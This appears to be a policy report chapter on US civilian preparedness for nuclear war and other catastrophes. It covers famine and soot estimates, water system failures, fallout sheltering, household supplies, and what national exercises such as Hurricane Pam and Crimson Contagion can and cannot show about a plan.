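In a nuclear winter, the harvests themselves would fail. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) simulated world corn production after wars that put different amounts of soot into the upper atmosphere. Annual production fell by 7 percent with 5 million metric tons of soot, from a small regional war, and by 80 percent with 150 million tons, from a global war. Recovery took 7 to 12 years. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, which could cut production by up to another 7 percent, with the worst damage six to eight years after the war.

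The best-known estimates of the resulting famine, quoted in *Extinction of the human species*, are more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Researchers made these estimates by adding soot to a climate model, using the resulting weather in crop and fishery models, and adding up the calories available in each country. They assumed that all international food trade stops and that people eat all stored food in the first year. The table gives their results for a case in which people eat half the grain normally fed to animals.

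| Soot (million metric tons) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Change in US food calories in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | +71% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | About the same |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | −33% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | −60% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | −79% |
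| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | −99% |

The fourth column shows how many people would starve if each country gave its remaining people just enough food to survive. American food calories rise in the mildest case because people eat animal feed. The United States grows enough feed to make up for a fairly bad harvest this way, but in the worst case there is almost no harvest to divert.

The results for the United States depend heavily on the assumption about stored food. The modelers assumed that war began in mid-May. At the beginning of June 2026, the country had about two years' worth of calories stored. In mid-November, with the corn harvest nearly finished, it had roughly five years' worth in corn alone. If officials stopped exports, ethanol production and most animal feeding, the second year after a November war might be very different from the last row of the table. They would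 have to act immediately, because at normal rates the country uses or exports enough corn each month to feed its people for more than five months.

That is a rough upper limit. It ignores spoilage and the fuel often needed to dry freshly harvested corn. It also assumes that the government could enforce rationing on farmers just after a nuclear war. Hoarding the crop would make things worse abroad, since the United States is the world's largest corn exporter. But a civilian-protection strategy could settle in advance who has the power to stop ethanol production and what would trigger the order. That would cost almost nothing and would also help after a supereruption.

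Researchers can check part of these crop models by comparing their normal yields with farm statistics, and their response to cold with harvest records after big volcanic eruptions, such as Tambora in 1815. But none of those eruptions darkened the sky nearly as much as the worst cases here would. Different crop models can also give similar results and all be wrong about the famine, because they all start with an assumed amount of soot.

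### How much soot?

The scientists disagree mainly about soot. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the famine estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predicted that the fires would produce and spread less soot, with milder effects on the climate.

The disagreement is about a series of physical steps. A bomb has to ignite buildings, and enough of the material in them has to burn. The separate fires may merge into a firestorm, whose heat drives smoke upward, or spread along a line and produce a lower plume. If the smoke stays in the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out fairly quickly. If it reaches the stratosphere, where there is no rain and little vertical mixing, it can stay for years.

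Congress asked the National Academies to review this research, and their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, came out in June 2025. The committee had access to classified modeling of the fires but did no modeling of its own. It did not say which war would lead to which outcome, and it did not settle the dispute over soot.

The committee criticized the scenarios in earlier research. Many studies assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than exist now, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed four cases for future work: 2,000 warheads in a war between major powers, 400 in a more limited one, 150 in a regional war, and a single explosion. The famine table's worst case uses 4,400 weapons on cities, more than twice the committee's largest total, which would also include targets outside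 cities. The table's regional wars mostly use 250 to 500 weapons, compared with the committee's 150. The committee acknowledged that the actual number could be higher or lower than any of these, but the 5-billion figure belongs to an extreme case, and officials should present it as one.

The committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would behave afterward. Nobody has good maps of how much burnable material modern cities contain. Historical city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. Researchers don't know how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or whether firefighters could do anything useful. Estimates of how the oceans would respond rely on a single model.

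Uncertainty also grows with each step. The 2024 federal assessment cited values from 6 percent to 100 percent for the share of smoke that stays in the upper atmosphere, about a 17-fold range. If the amount of fuel and the share that burns were each uncertain by a factor of two, the final amount of soot would have a nearly 70-fold range, wide enough for outcomes from a poor harvest to a famine.

Wildfires provide a partial check on the nuclear winter models. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, then circled the globe for months, as the models predict. This supports the later part of the chain. But those fires lofted at most about 20,000 tons of soot, 1/250 as much as the smallest war in the table, and they burned forests rather than cities. Burn experiments and surveys of city materials could narrow the range further,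 but no experiment can show which cities a president or a general would attack, or how many.

The committee recommended that federal agencies have several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have done for decades. At the launch, speakers urged researchers to study the "realm of possible outcomes" and pay less attention to extremes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is good advice for research, but relief planners still need to consider the extreme cases because they account for most of the possible deaths. FEMA could plan in detail for the cases in the middle of the table, where diverting feed and rationing stocks would save the most Americans, and do cheaper research on the case in the last row.

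### Growing food with little sunlight

Some of that research concerns what to eat when normal crops fail. Farmers could start by planting varieties that mature faster. Shi and colleagues found that matching corn varieties to the changing temperatures could raise production by 10 percent over the recovery period. They warned that there might not be enough of the right seed, and proposed preparing regional kits of seed and equipment in advance. A 10 percent increase would add little food if the harvest were very small, but it could help a good deal after a moderate war.

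Other foods need little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on wood, some bacteria turn natural gas into protein, and factories can make sugar from plant fiber. Seaweed needs some light but tolerates cold water. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether people could get a balanced diet from such "resilient foods" after a war that produced 150 million tons of soot. The study relies on climate models because nobody has observed a nuclear winter. It also lists damage to industry, energy supplies and trade, and possible harmful government policies, as major uncertainties.

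The loss of industry is the main weakness in relying on resilient foods in the United States. Making sugar from wood fiber requires a working factory, chemicals, power and skilled staff, and the country might have few of these after a direct attack. Resilient foods would be much more practical after a supereruption on another continent, because American factories would be undamaged.

Island countries far from the war are also in a better position. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models New Zealand under nuclear winters of differing severity and calculates how it could feed itself on frost-resistant crops. The model assumes no trade, even with Australia, and excludes food already stored for export because it would soon run out. These assumptions are sensibly cautious, but without trade New Zealand would also lose imported fuel and machine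 parts, so the crop plan depends on farmers being able to work their land without them.

Governments could test many emergency food measures in peacetime. A paper mill could try switching to sugar production, and officials could record how many weeks it took and what went wrong. Farmers could grow a trial plot of cold-tolerant crops under shade. But nobody can test in advance whether hundreds of factories would all manage to switch at the same time in the first year of a food shortage.

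### When power and water fail

Food shortages take days or weeks to become dangerous, but people can die of thirst in a few days. Many city water systems keep about a day's normal supply in towers and reservoirs. In a blackout, these drain by gravity while backup generators run the pumps and treatment plants. At the failure rate FEMA expects, about 15 out of 100 waterworks with a single generator would have no working generator after the first day.

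A second generator makes a complete loss of generator power much less likely. If each has a 15 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 2.25 percent. The real figure is probably higher because the same flood or bad fuel could stop both.

After that the failures feed each other:

- When pumps stop, pressure in the pipes drops, and dirty groundwater can leak in. People then have to boil their water, which an electric stove can't do in a blackout.
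- Sewage pumps stop too, and waste backs up into streets and basements.
- Filling stations can't pump fuel, so staff have trouble getting to work and trucks can't deliver diesel to the generators that are still running.
- Treatment plants use up their chlorine and other chemicals.
- Hospitals have generators, but they also need running water. A single dialysis session takes well over 100 liters. As homes become unlivable, hospitals fill with people who depend on oxygen machines or refrigerated medicine.

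The exact order would vary by city. A town whose water flows downhill from a mountain reservoir might have running water for weeks, while a high-rise building can lose pressure on its upper floors within minutes.

Trucks can't replace water pipes. FEMA usually advises storing a gallon of water per person per day for drinking and basic hygiene. For the whole country, that would weigh about 1.3 million metric tons a day, more than six times as much as the grain ration, and fill over 64,000 trucks. Even supplying a tenth of the population would take 6,400 truckloads a day. One tanker of diesel can keep a pumping station running that supplies far more water than the tanker could carry, so a plan for a long, widespread blackout should give waterworks fuel before almost anyone else.

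Utilities can check much of this themselves. A waterworks can disconnect from the grid for three days to see whether its generators last, and its engineers can measure how fast the towers drain. Smaller blackouts also provide data. A single test can't reproduce the competition for fuel, repair crews and spare parts when thousands of utilities need them in the same week.

### Sheltering from fallout

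Anyone near the path of fallout from a nuclear explosion needs shelter with enough solid material between them and the radioactive dust on the ground and roof. The 2025 National Academies study did not cover fallout, but the basic shielding calculation is old and well tested.

Fallout weakens quickly. Its radiation falls roughly tenfold each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. Written as a formula, the dose rate after t hours is R × t^−1.2, where R is the rate after one hour. Suppose R is 2 sieverts an hour, which is very dangerous, since 4 to 5 sieverts over a short time kills about half the people who get no treatment. Adding up the dose from the first hour to the end of the first day gives:

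| Where a person spends the first day | Share of radiation that gets in | Dose (sieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | All | 4.7 |
| Wooden house | About a third | 1.6 |
| Basement | About a tenth | 0.5 |
| Middle of a large concrete building | About a hundredth | 0.05 |

The outdoor dose on the second day would be only about 0.7 sieverts, so people can avoid most of the danger by spending the first day in an ordinary basement, without building anything.

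Leaving shelter early can greatly increase a family's radiation dose. A family that sets off after one hour and sits in traffic for four hours inside the fallout zone would receive almost 2.8 sieverts if the car gave no protection, nearly six times the dose from a day in the basement. An hour's walk that starts after 24 hours gives about a thirtieth of the dose from the same walk started after one hour.

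The number of lives saved depends directly on how many people follow the advice. In a simple example, 100,000 people are in this zone, half of those who stay outdoors die, and everyone in a basement survives. If nobody shelters in basements, 50,000 people die. If half do, 25,000 die, and if 90 percent do, 5,000 die.

The example's assumptions about radiation are much easier to check than its assumptions about behavior. Scientists measured the decay of fallout during weapons tests, and engineers can measure how well a building blocks radiation. But the example also assumes that people hear a warning, believe it, have a basement or a large building nearby, and stay there even if their children are at a school across town. The 2022 Act directs planners to expect communications to fail, which means many people would need to know before the explosion what to do when it happens. A survey can measure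 whether they know this, but it cannot show how many would leave the basement to look for their children.

### What households have in store

A household that shelters for a day or loses power for a week has to rely on the supplies it already has. FEMA surveys Americans every year on how prepared they are. According to Risk and Resilience Hub's *Are Americans Prepared for Disasters?*, the 2023 survey received more than 7,600 responses. Forty-eight percent of people said they had assembled or updated emergency supplies in the previous year, and 37 percent said they had made a plan.

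FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey* (2024) found that 51 percent of adults believed they were prepared for a disaster, up from 42 percent in 2017. But the figure had reached 59 percent in 2019, before the pandemic, according to American Rifleman's *FEMA Notes Decline In Disaster Preparedness*.

People's confidence is a poor guide to how long they could cope. FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, which presents the following year's survey, found that many people had supplies but few could last more than two weeks without water or power. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC 2021) asked about specific plans and found that 44 percent of respondents had none of those FEMA recommends and fewer than 3 percent had all of them. The most common was storing copies of important documents, which only a third had done and which would not help in a water shortage.

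With 7,600 responses, the random error in a figure like 51 percent is only about one percentage point. A larger problem is that the answers are self-reported. Someone who bought batteries last spring may report having supplies. Researchers could check by visiting a sample of homes and counting the water bottles, or by asking volunteers to turn off their water and power for a weekend. Extending the shutoff to a month would be unethical, so there is very little evidence on how households would behave in the fourth week.

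Other governments set more definite targets. Sweden sent a brochure on crisis and war to every household in 2024, asking people to be able to manage for a week. It argues, persuasively, that responders can concentrate on people who can't look after themselves if everyone else can wait. Japan, which expects earthquakes, advises keeping at least three days of food and water, and preferably a week's worth. Britain's Prepare website, opened in 2024, lists things to keep at home, such as bottled water, a flashlight and food that needs no cooking.

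### Who can manage without government help

The 2022 Act aims for "non-reliance on government relief", and FEMA now emphasizes the same idea. Its September 2026 campaign called preparedness a civic responsibility and a patriotic duty, and praised Americans as self-reliant and resourceful (FEMA, 2026). The advice to make a plan and gather supplies is good, and realistic for most families facing a few days without power.

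Preparing for two weeks is harder. A family of four needs about 34 kilograms of dry food, which is cheap and fits in a closet. It also needs 56 gallons of water, which weighs over 200 kilograms and fits in a garage but may not fit in a small apartment. Renters often can't install a generator or a wood stove, and people in shelters or on the street have nowhere to store anything.

The 2024 survey also found that cost stopped some people from preparing and that many worried about paying their bills. In a survey of nearly 3,000 adults reported by Grist (2025), employed people were more likely than unemployed people to say they were prepared. People who had lived through a disaster were also more likely to have supplies and an evacuation plan. Advice can teach some of what people learn from living through a disaster, but it can't make up for a lack of income.

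Illness sets the firmest limit on how far a household can rely on its own supplies. A person on dialysis usually needs treatment three times a week. Someone with diabetes may need refrigerated insulin, and insurers often won't pay for a large reserve. These people would need a clinic with a generator and a fuel contract, which a government or company has to arrange.

According to American Rifleman, 72 percent of Americans in the 2024 survey expected help from family and friends after a disaster, and 53 percent expected it from local, regional, state or federal government. Family help works well after a tornado, when relatives in the next county still have power, but in a 20-state blackout those relatives would have lost power too.

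Households also cannot store enough food for the longest emergencies. If agriculture took seven years to recover, a family of four would need about six tons of grain and would have to keep it dry and safe from rats the whole time. A public reserve would be much cheaper per person. At the farm prices USDA forecast in October, a year's calories for one person cost about $40 in corn or $50 in wheat. An extra year's supply of corn for the whole country would cost about $14 billion, plus storage. Buying nearly a fifth of one year's crop would push up the price, so the government would have to spread its purchases over several years.

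Whether that is worth the money depends on how likely a lasting loss of harvests is, which experts dispute. A smaller target would be easier to justify. FEMA could ask households that are able to store two weeks of food and water to do so, supply containers and staples to those that can't afford them, and keep a register of people who need powered medical equipment. Under the power outage annex, an area's blackout counts as long after two weeks, and even the better-prepared households in FEMA's survey said they could last only about that long.

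## What exercises can and cannot show about a plan

The 2022 Act requires a national exercise of the civilian-protection strategy. The provision's heading uses the word "validation", but its text in the U.S. Code sets the more modest aim "to test and enhance" how the strategy works in practice. Exercises can improve a plan by exposing conflicting powers, unanswered phones and buses without drivers before lives depend on it. They are much less useful for validating a plan, since it can succeed in a rehearsal and still fail in a catastrophe. The Act also doesn't require the exercise to simulate the five assumptions that planners must use, so FEMA could hold one in which every governor can still be reached.

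### Discussions, functional exercises and full-scale exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a scenario together. A facilitator might tell them that a blackout has lasted three days and ask who will send fuel to the hospitals. These exercises cost little and quickly bring out disagreements about who is in charge, but they don't test whether a participant who promises 40 fuel trucks could find them.

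In a functional exercise, staff work in their real emergency centers and make decisions as messages arrive, but no crews go out. A full-scale exercise also sends out crews. NACCHO, which represents local health departments, gives the example of firefighters decontaminating mock victims. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* explains that full-scale exercises need the most support, usually including a large site and close attention to safety.

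In March 2025 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency led a full-scale exercise called Cobalt Magnet. More than 3,000 people from over 100 organizations spent a week responding to a release from a fictional nuclear power plant in Michigan, according to the Nevada National Security Sites presentation *Exercise Update* (2026). The simulated plume drifted across Lake Erie into Canada, so American and Canadian officials had to coordinate their response.

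### From objectives to corrections

Most US agencies follow FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Doctrine* (2020). Planners first choose objectives and link each to a capability, such as public warning or emergency communications. A good objective is specific enough that people can fail it, such as "deliver diesel to 20 hospitals within 24 hours without using phones" rather than "improve coordination."

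Evaluators watch the participants and record what they do. FEMA's standard forms have four ratings, from performing a task without challenges to being unable to perform it. After the exercise, the evaluators write an after-action report, which FEMA combines with an improvement plan. The combined document should list strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions, and assign each action to someone with a deadline. A later exercise can test whether the correction worked.

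In Cobalt Magnet, evaluators submitted more than 1,800 observations and made over 40 follow-up calls, which they reduced to 31 areas for improvement and 28 best practices. NNSS says one reason the exercise gave a more authentic picture of readiness is that it was ungraded. People are probably more candid when they aren't being graded, but Congress couldn't use an ungraded exercise to decide whether a strategy had passed.

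### National exercises since 2000

In 1998 a Senate committee noted that few top officials had ever fully taken part in preparedness exercises. It ordered an exercise that included them, which led to four large exercises known as TOPOFF, for "top officials". After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required national exercises at least every two years and widened their focus from senior federal officials to every level of government. The table uses the descriptions in the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026).

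| Exercise | Scenario |
|---|---|
| TOPOFF, 2000–2007 | Terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction |
| 2014 | Earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest |
| 2016 | Five exercises on international threats that needed a response at home |
| 2018 | Major hurricane in the Mid-Atlantic states |
| 2020 | Cyberattack (FEMA canceled most of it because of COVID-19) |
| 2022 | Earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, with tsunamis and a large oil spill |
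| 2024 | Hurricane in Hawaii, with damage to Honolulu Harbor and cyberattacks in Guam |
| 2026 | Cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure |

The government does not publish reports on the results of the recent exercises, so outsiders can learn what the scenarios were but not how well participants responded. DHS did release a summary of the second TOPOFF exercise, held in May 2003. The exercise involved more than 8,500 people, cost about $16 million, and simulated a radioactive bomb in Seattle and an outbreak of plague in Chicago. One problem was that officials received conflicting predictions of where the radioactive material would spread.

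The current exercise, National Level Exercise 2026, began in April and will end in 2027. In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organization facilitates cyberattacks that damage infrastructure. Participants include the state of Colorado, FEMA's regional office for that area, other federal agencies, and the trade association for investor-owned electric companies. They are supposed to practice sharing information, managing resources and warning the public, and to validate the federal government's ability to coordinate.

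This scenario is close to the 20-state blackout described earlier, and FEMA could learn a lot from it about the failure of power and communications. But the published objectives do not include feeding or sheltering people after state governments have stopped working, and Colorado is taking part as a functioning state. The Congressional Research Service does not describe this exercise as the one required by the 2022 Act. FEMA couldn't simply decide to make the next exercise harsher, because a National Security Council committee often sets the priorities that guide the scenario. Congress could write more specific instructions into law.

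### Findings that nobody followed up

An exercise improves a plan only if someone corrects the faults it exposes. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012) found that FEMA had not given clear guidance on how to track corrective actions from national exercises or which to finish first. In 2020, GAO reported that FEMA still had no formal way to track corrective actions and had completed after-action reviews for only 29 percent of the disasters from 2017 through 2019.

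The Congressional Research Service warned, citing GAO's report, that the benefits of national exercises could be lost without better accountability. DHS agreed with GAO and set up a Continuous Improvement Program and an Issue Resolution System, which prioritize reports on disasters and set deadlines for finishing them. These steps are sensible, but finishing a report doesn't ensure that faults are corrected. The Energy Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also run their own large exercises, and no rule requires them to combine their findings with FEMA's.

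GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) describes the same problem with disease exercises. Federal agencies held 74 joint exercises on biological threats from 2009 through 2019. GAO examined 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks and identified more than 500 findings. But the agencies did not routinely study such results together to find recurring faults and their causes.

Officials also have reasons not to write down what went wrong. A paper from the National Academies lists concern about legal liability among the barriers to useful after-action reports, and notes that health agencies have no standard way to conduct the reviews. Keeping a report secret may make its authors more candid, but it also makes it easier for an agency to repeatedly ignore the same finding.

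### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Emergency planners had worried for years about a hurricane hitting New Orleans. After a near miss in 1998, Louisiana officials asked FEMA to pay for a plan, but the main work did not begin until 2004. The Senate homeland security committee describes this effort in *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of its report on Katrina. Planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they invented a storm called Pam and wrote the plan by working through its effects, whereas planners usually write a plan first and then test it.

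In July 2004 the company IEM ran eight days of workshops in which more than 300 officials discussed an imagined hurricane, a slow-moving Category 3 storm that left 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans. Their discussions produced a 120-page draft plan. Katrina struck 13 months later. The Senate testimony of IEM's president, Beriwal's *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), compares the company's projections with early data from Katrina.

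| | Projected for Pam | Katrina, as known in January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,000 | 881,000 |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | 60,000 |
| People displaced | 1.1 million in Louisiana | 1 million, mostly from Louisiana |
| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | Over 60,000 | About 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |

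Most of the projected damage was very close to what happened, but the projected deaths were far too high. Beriwal attributes the difference to the high evacuation rate and suggests that Pam's frightening projections encouraged officials to act. This may be part of the explanation. If 10 to 20 percent of people stayed rather than 64 percent, the number in danger was lower by a factor of about three to six, but deaths were lower than projected by a factor of about 15, even if everyone missing had died. The model must also have been too pessimistic in other ways, or Katrina, which moved faster than Pam, was less deadly for the people who stayed.

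The Pam exercise left out some important subjects. FEMA thought the state's 14-part proposal cost too much, so the state cut six parts, including evacuation before landfall. FEMA witnesses told the Senate committee that other plans already covered evacuation and that the money would do more good elsewhere. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Susan Collins blamed the cuts, saying the states had wanted to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees but had settled for a milder one. Pam simulated water flowing over the levees, not the breaches that occurred in Katrina.

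Officials also ran out of time. They postponed a session in September 2004 because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel, although it eventually committed more than $1.5 million to the project. They did not hold a workshop on transportation until late July 2005. Participants judged planning for buses and passengers less than 10 percent complete. They called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before landfall, and a New Orleans official warned that the city lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the buses before Katrina arrived a month later. The workshops never covered feeding, communications, security or command, and the first three are among the basic needs in the 2022 Act.

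Some of the work did help. Rescuers used a method from the workshops, taking people by boat and helicopter to the nearest high ground so that crews could return quickly for others. Medical staff set up two of the three treatment areas that the planners had chosen. But crews left many people on dry ground for days without food or water, because nobody had solved the transportation problem. Beriwal, whose company had an interest in the answer, told senators that the exercise saved lives. The Senate committee agreed that it had improved the response but concluded that officials had applied far too few of its lessons.

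Priorities were part of the reason. According to PBS (2006), only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises listed for 2004 concerned hurricanes.

### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

In August 2019 HHS ran a four-day functional exercise on pandemic influenza called Crimson Contagion. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of bird flu in China and carried it home, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to be hospitalized and 586,000 to die.

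HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) anticipated many of the problems of the next year:

- HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign work to other departments and no money to pay them for it.
- The country couldn't make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and other countries would probably keep their own supplies.
- HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately, and participants didn't know how they could use the Defense Production Act to get factories to help.
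- HHS and FEMA used separate computer systems, so staff had to retype requests from one into the other.
- States sent requests for supplies as essays because there was no standard form. When nobody acknowledged them, some sent them again.
- Closing schools would cost Chicago about $40 million a week and deprive some children of their only hot meals.

The exercise missed other problems because of when it started and which virus it used. Play began 47 days after doctors identified the first American case, when HHS had already declared an emergency. Participants therefore skipped the weeks in which officials have to detect a new disease and develop a test for it, work that went badly with COVID-19. The imaginary influenza virus also responded to existing antiviral drugs, and the government had a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose. COVID-19 was not influenza, and there was no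 vaccine or proven drug for it at the start. Only 13 of the 71 biological exercises whose scenarios GAO could identify involved a natural human disease other than influenza.

One of the exercise's legal conclusions also turned out to be wrong. HHS reported that money from FEMA's disaster fund would probably not be available, because the Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster doesn't mention pandemics. President Trump approved major disaster declarations for COVID-19 anyway. Participants were right that the law was unclear, but they couldn't learn from an exercise how a president would resolve it.

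HHS finished its report in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first US case of COVID-19. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that they had been unable to act on the findings before the pandemic response began. HHS had restricted the report to people who needed to know, and the public got it only in September 2020, through a freedom of information request. Some participants did benefit from the exercise. In CNA's podcast *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, state officials discuss how its lessons shaped their response.

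| | Hurricane Pam | Crimson Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the real disaster | 13 months | About 5 months |
| What it foresaw | Flooding, displacement, the need for buses | Shortages of supplies, weak federal leadership, costs of closing schools |
| What it missed or left out | Levee breaches, evacuation before landfall | Early detection and testing, a disease other than influenza |
| What was ready in time | Rescue method, medical areas | Some state preparations |
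| What was not | Buses, hospital evacuation, food | HHS's powers, funding, domestic production |

In both cases, officials learned about serious faults and then failed to correct most of them in time. Some of the delay, such as the dispute over $15,000, was avoidable, but nobody can build a mask industry in five months. Beriwal estimates that writing a plan, training people to use it and testing it normally takes two and a half to four and a half years. An exercise held after a threat becomes urgent will probably come too late for officials to fix anything expensive. In its 2022 review of the COVID-19 response, the Senate committee recalled its earlier finding that officials had ignored long-term warnings before Katrina (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022)).

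### Why one success proves little

Suppose FEMA holds the exercise and the strategy works. Let p be the chance that the strategy fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent and fairly represent real catastrophes, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often rule out only values of p that would make the observed record less than 5 percent likely, so they find the highest failure rate still possible at this 95 percent confidence level by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

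| Successes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate still possible | Years needed at one exercise every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Less than 1 |
| 10 | 26% | 18 |
| 29 | 10% | 56 |
| 59 | 5% | 116 |

One success is therefore very weak evidence that a plan works, because a plan that fails 95 percent of the time will succeed once in 20 attempts. Even after ten successes, which FEMA would need 18 years to collect, the failure rate could be about one in four.

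Officials can learn much more from a failed exercise than from a successful one. If trucks don't reach a city because nobody can authorize the fuel, a single exercise shows that the plan can fail and where. So officials should want exercises that are likely to find faults, even though a smooth one looks better in a report to Congress.

### Why real exercises are weaker evidence still

The table overstates what successful exercises show about a plan, because exercises are neither independent nor representative. The same staff often rehearse the same plan and get better at handling the kind of disaster they have practiced. This is good preparation, but it means that ten successes by the same team are weaker evidence than ten independent successes would be.

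Participants usually know the date of an exercise, so they can charge their radios and read the plan beforehand. The government can also call off an exercise when it is overstretched, as FEMA did with most of the national exercise planned for 2020. National exercises therefore tend to take place when officials have time for them, which they would not have in the emergencies the 2022 Act concerns.

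Most people who take part in an exercise do so willingly. In Crimson Contagion, 12 states took part and HHS staff simulated the others as needed. A simulated state hoards masks only if someone writes that into the script. Participants also don't go hungry or have to choose between a hospital shift and a sick child, so they may follow a rationing order that a frightened parent would ignore in a real emergency.

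Organizers also simplify exercises, which can make a plan look worse than it is as well as better. In Crimson Contagion, the CDC did not use all its normal systems for collecting and sending information, and nobody updated the database that showed where antiviral drugs were available. HHS acknowledged that such artificial conditions explained some of the confusion.

Finally, each exercise covers only one of many possible scenarios. A strategy that works after an earthquake in Oregon might fail in a pandemic, when crews from other states can't come to help.

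Suppose a sound plan succeeds in 99 percent of exercises and would work in most real catastrophes. A bad plan depends on working phones and would fail in most catastrophes, but it succeeds in 95 percent of exercises because organizers leave the phones on. The sound plan has a 90 percent chance of ten successes in a row, and the bad plan has a 60 percent chance. After seeing a plan succeed ten times over 20 years, an observer who was undecided at the start would put the odds that it is sound at only about three to two, and she would learn more from one exercise with the phones off.

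### Other ways to test a plan

Officials can test parts of a plan far more often than the whole. In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency planned a drill in which water utilities had to keep running without reliable phones or internet. According to CalMutuals (2026), an association of California water companies, staff would have no email and little or no remote access to their control systems. Many utilities can take part at once. If 300 typical utilities all succeeded, the overall failure rate in such a drill would probably be no higher than about 1 percent. Volunteers are probably better prepared than average, so officials would learn more by choosing utilities at random.

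Testing each part of a plan separately doesn't show whether the parts work together. If a plan needs five independent parts and each works 90 percent of the time, all five will work only 59 percent of the time. The parts may also compete for the same supplies, for example when waterworks and hospitals both depend on one diesel supplier.

Participants in an unannounced drill can't prepare for a known date. Janet Napolitano, homeland security secretary under President Obama, told FEMA that most drills should come with little or no notice and test a single function. The Federation of American Scientists' *DHS Plans to “Improve” National Emergency Exercises* reports that Napolitano also wanted the largest exercises to respond to events in the field instead of only following a script. In a small drill, an official could call a FEMA regional office at three in the morning to check whether its staff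 can reach headquarters by radio. Five drills a month would give FEMA about 60 results in a year, enough to show a failure rate below 5 percent if none failed. Full-scale surprise exercises are harder to justify because they could disrupt hospitals or frighten the public.

The stress tests described earlier cover many more scenarios than live exercises because they use calculations instead of crews. Analysts might combine three lengths of blackout, four sizes of affected area, two seasons, two levels of military help and two levels of generator failure, which makes 96 cases. They could calculate how many people would run out of water in each, and choose one of the worst for a live exercise. But a model includes only the problems its designers thought of, so unless they account for the bus drivers being unqualified, the results will be calculated as if the drivers were qualified.

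Some exercises are designed to find such omissions. HSToday's *Bridging the Cyber-Physical Divide* describes a series of exercises in which participants had to think of everything that could go wrong rather than propose solutions. In it, Erik Hooks, a former deputy administrator of FEMA, says that existing plans and legal powers do not fully fit a chain of failures started by a cyberattack.

An independent opponent, which security specialists call a red team, goes further by trying to defeat the plan. Its members should not work for the agency that wrote the plan and should be free to use the same tricks as a real attacker. AI has made part of this work cheap. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in the British tests. At that price, 59 attacks on a copy of a utility's network would cost about $10,000 in model use, though building a realistic copy would cost far more.

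Agencies can also compare a plan's predictions with what happened in smaller disasters, as IEM did with Katrina. Real disasters involve fear, exhaustion and bad luck that exercise organizers can't script. But these disasters leave most of the country unharmed, so a plan can succeed by relying on outside help that a catastrophe would remove.

### Exercises on cyberattacks and AI emergencies

Cyber exercises have come closer to the conditions in the 2022 Act. CISA's *Cyber Storm* describes a 2008 exercise with five countries, nine states and more than 40 companies. It involved the chemical, information technology, communications and transportation sectors, but only communications and transportation are on the Act's list of systems that may fail. In May 2026 an exercise in Tampa simulated an attack on the region's water systems that spread to other essential services and nearby military operations,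 according to Cyber Florida's *Successful Multi-Sector Cyber Exercise Strengthens Tampa Bay Preparedness* (2026). The Tampa exercise is closer to the Act's scenario because an attack that cuts off a city's water could also keep the military from helping.

Exercises about AI are newer. In June 2024 CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, in which more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours discussing an attack on a system that used AI. CISA held a second exercise that September and used the lessons to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can share information about such incidents. That is a good result for a few hours of discussion, but sharing under the guide is voluntary, and participants did not have to contain a real AI system or help anyone harmed by one.

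Other games examine how an AI emergency might arise. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies and decide what to develop and which policies to adopt. In 2024 its organizers reported on 43 games over four years. Races to develop AI tended to be destabilizing, and players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. The security of AI developers' computer systems was also critical. These findings are useful as warnings but aren't forecasts, because the designers decided how AI progresses in the game, and playing it 43 times cannot show whether their assumptions are right.

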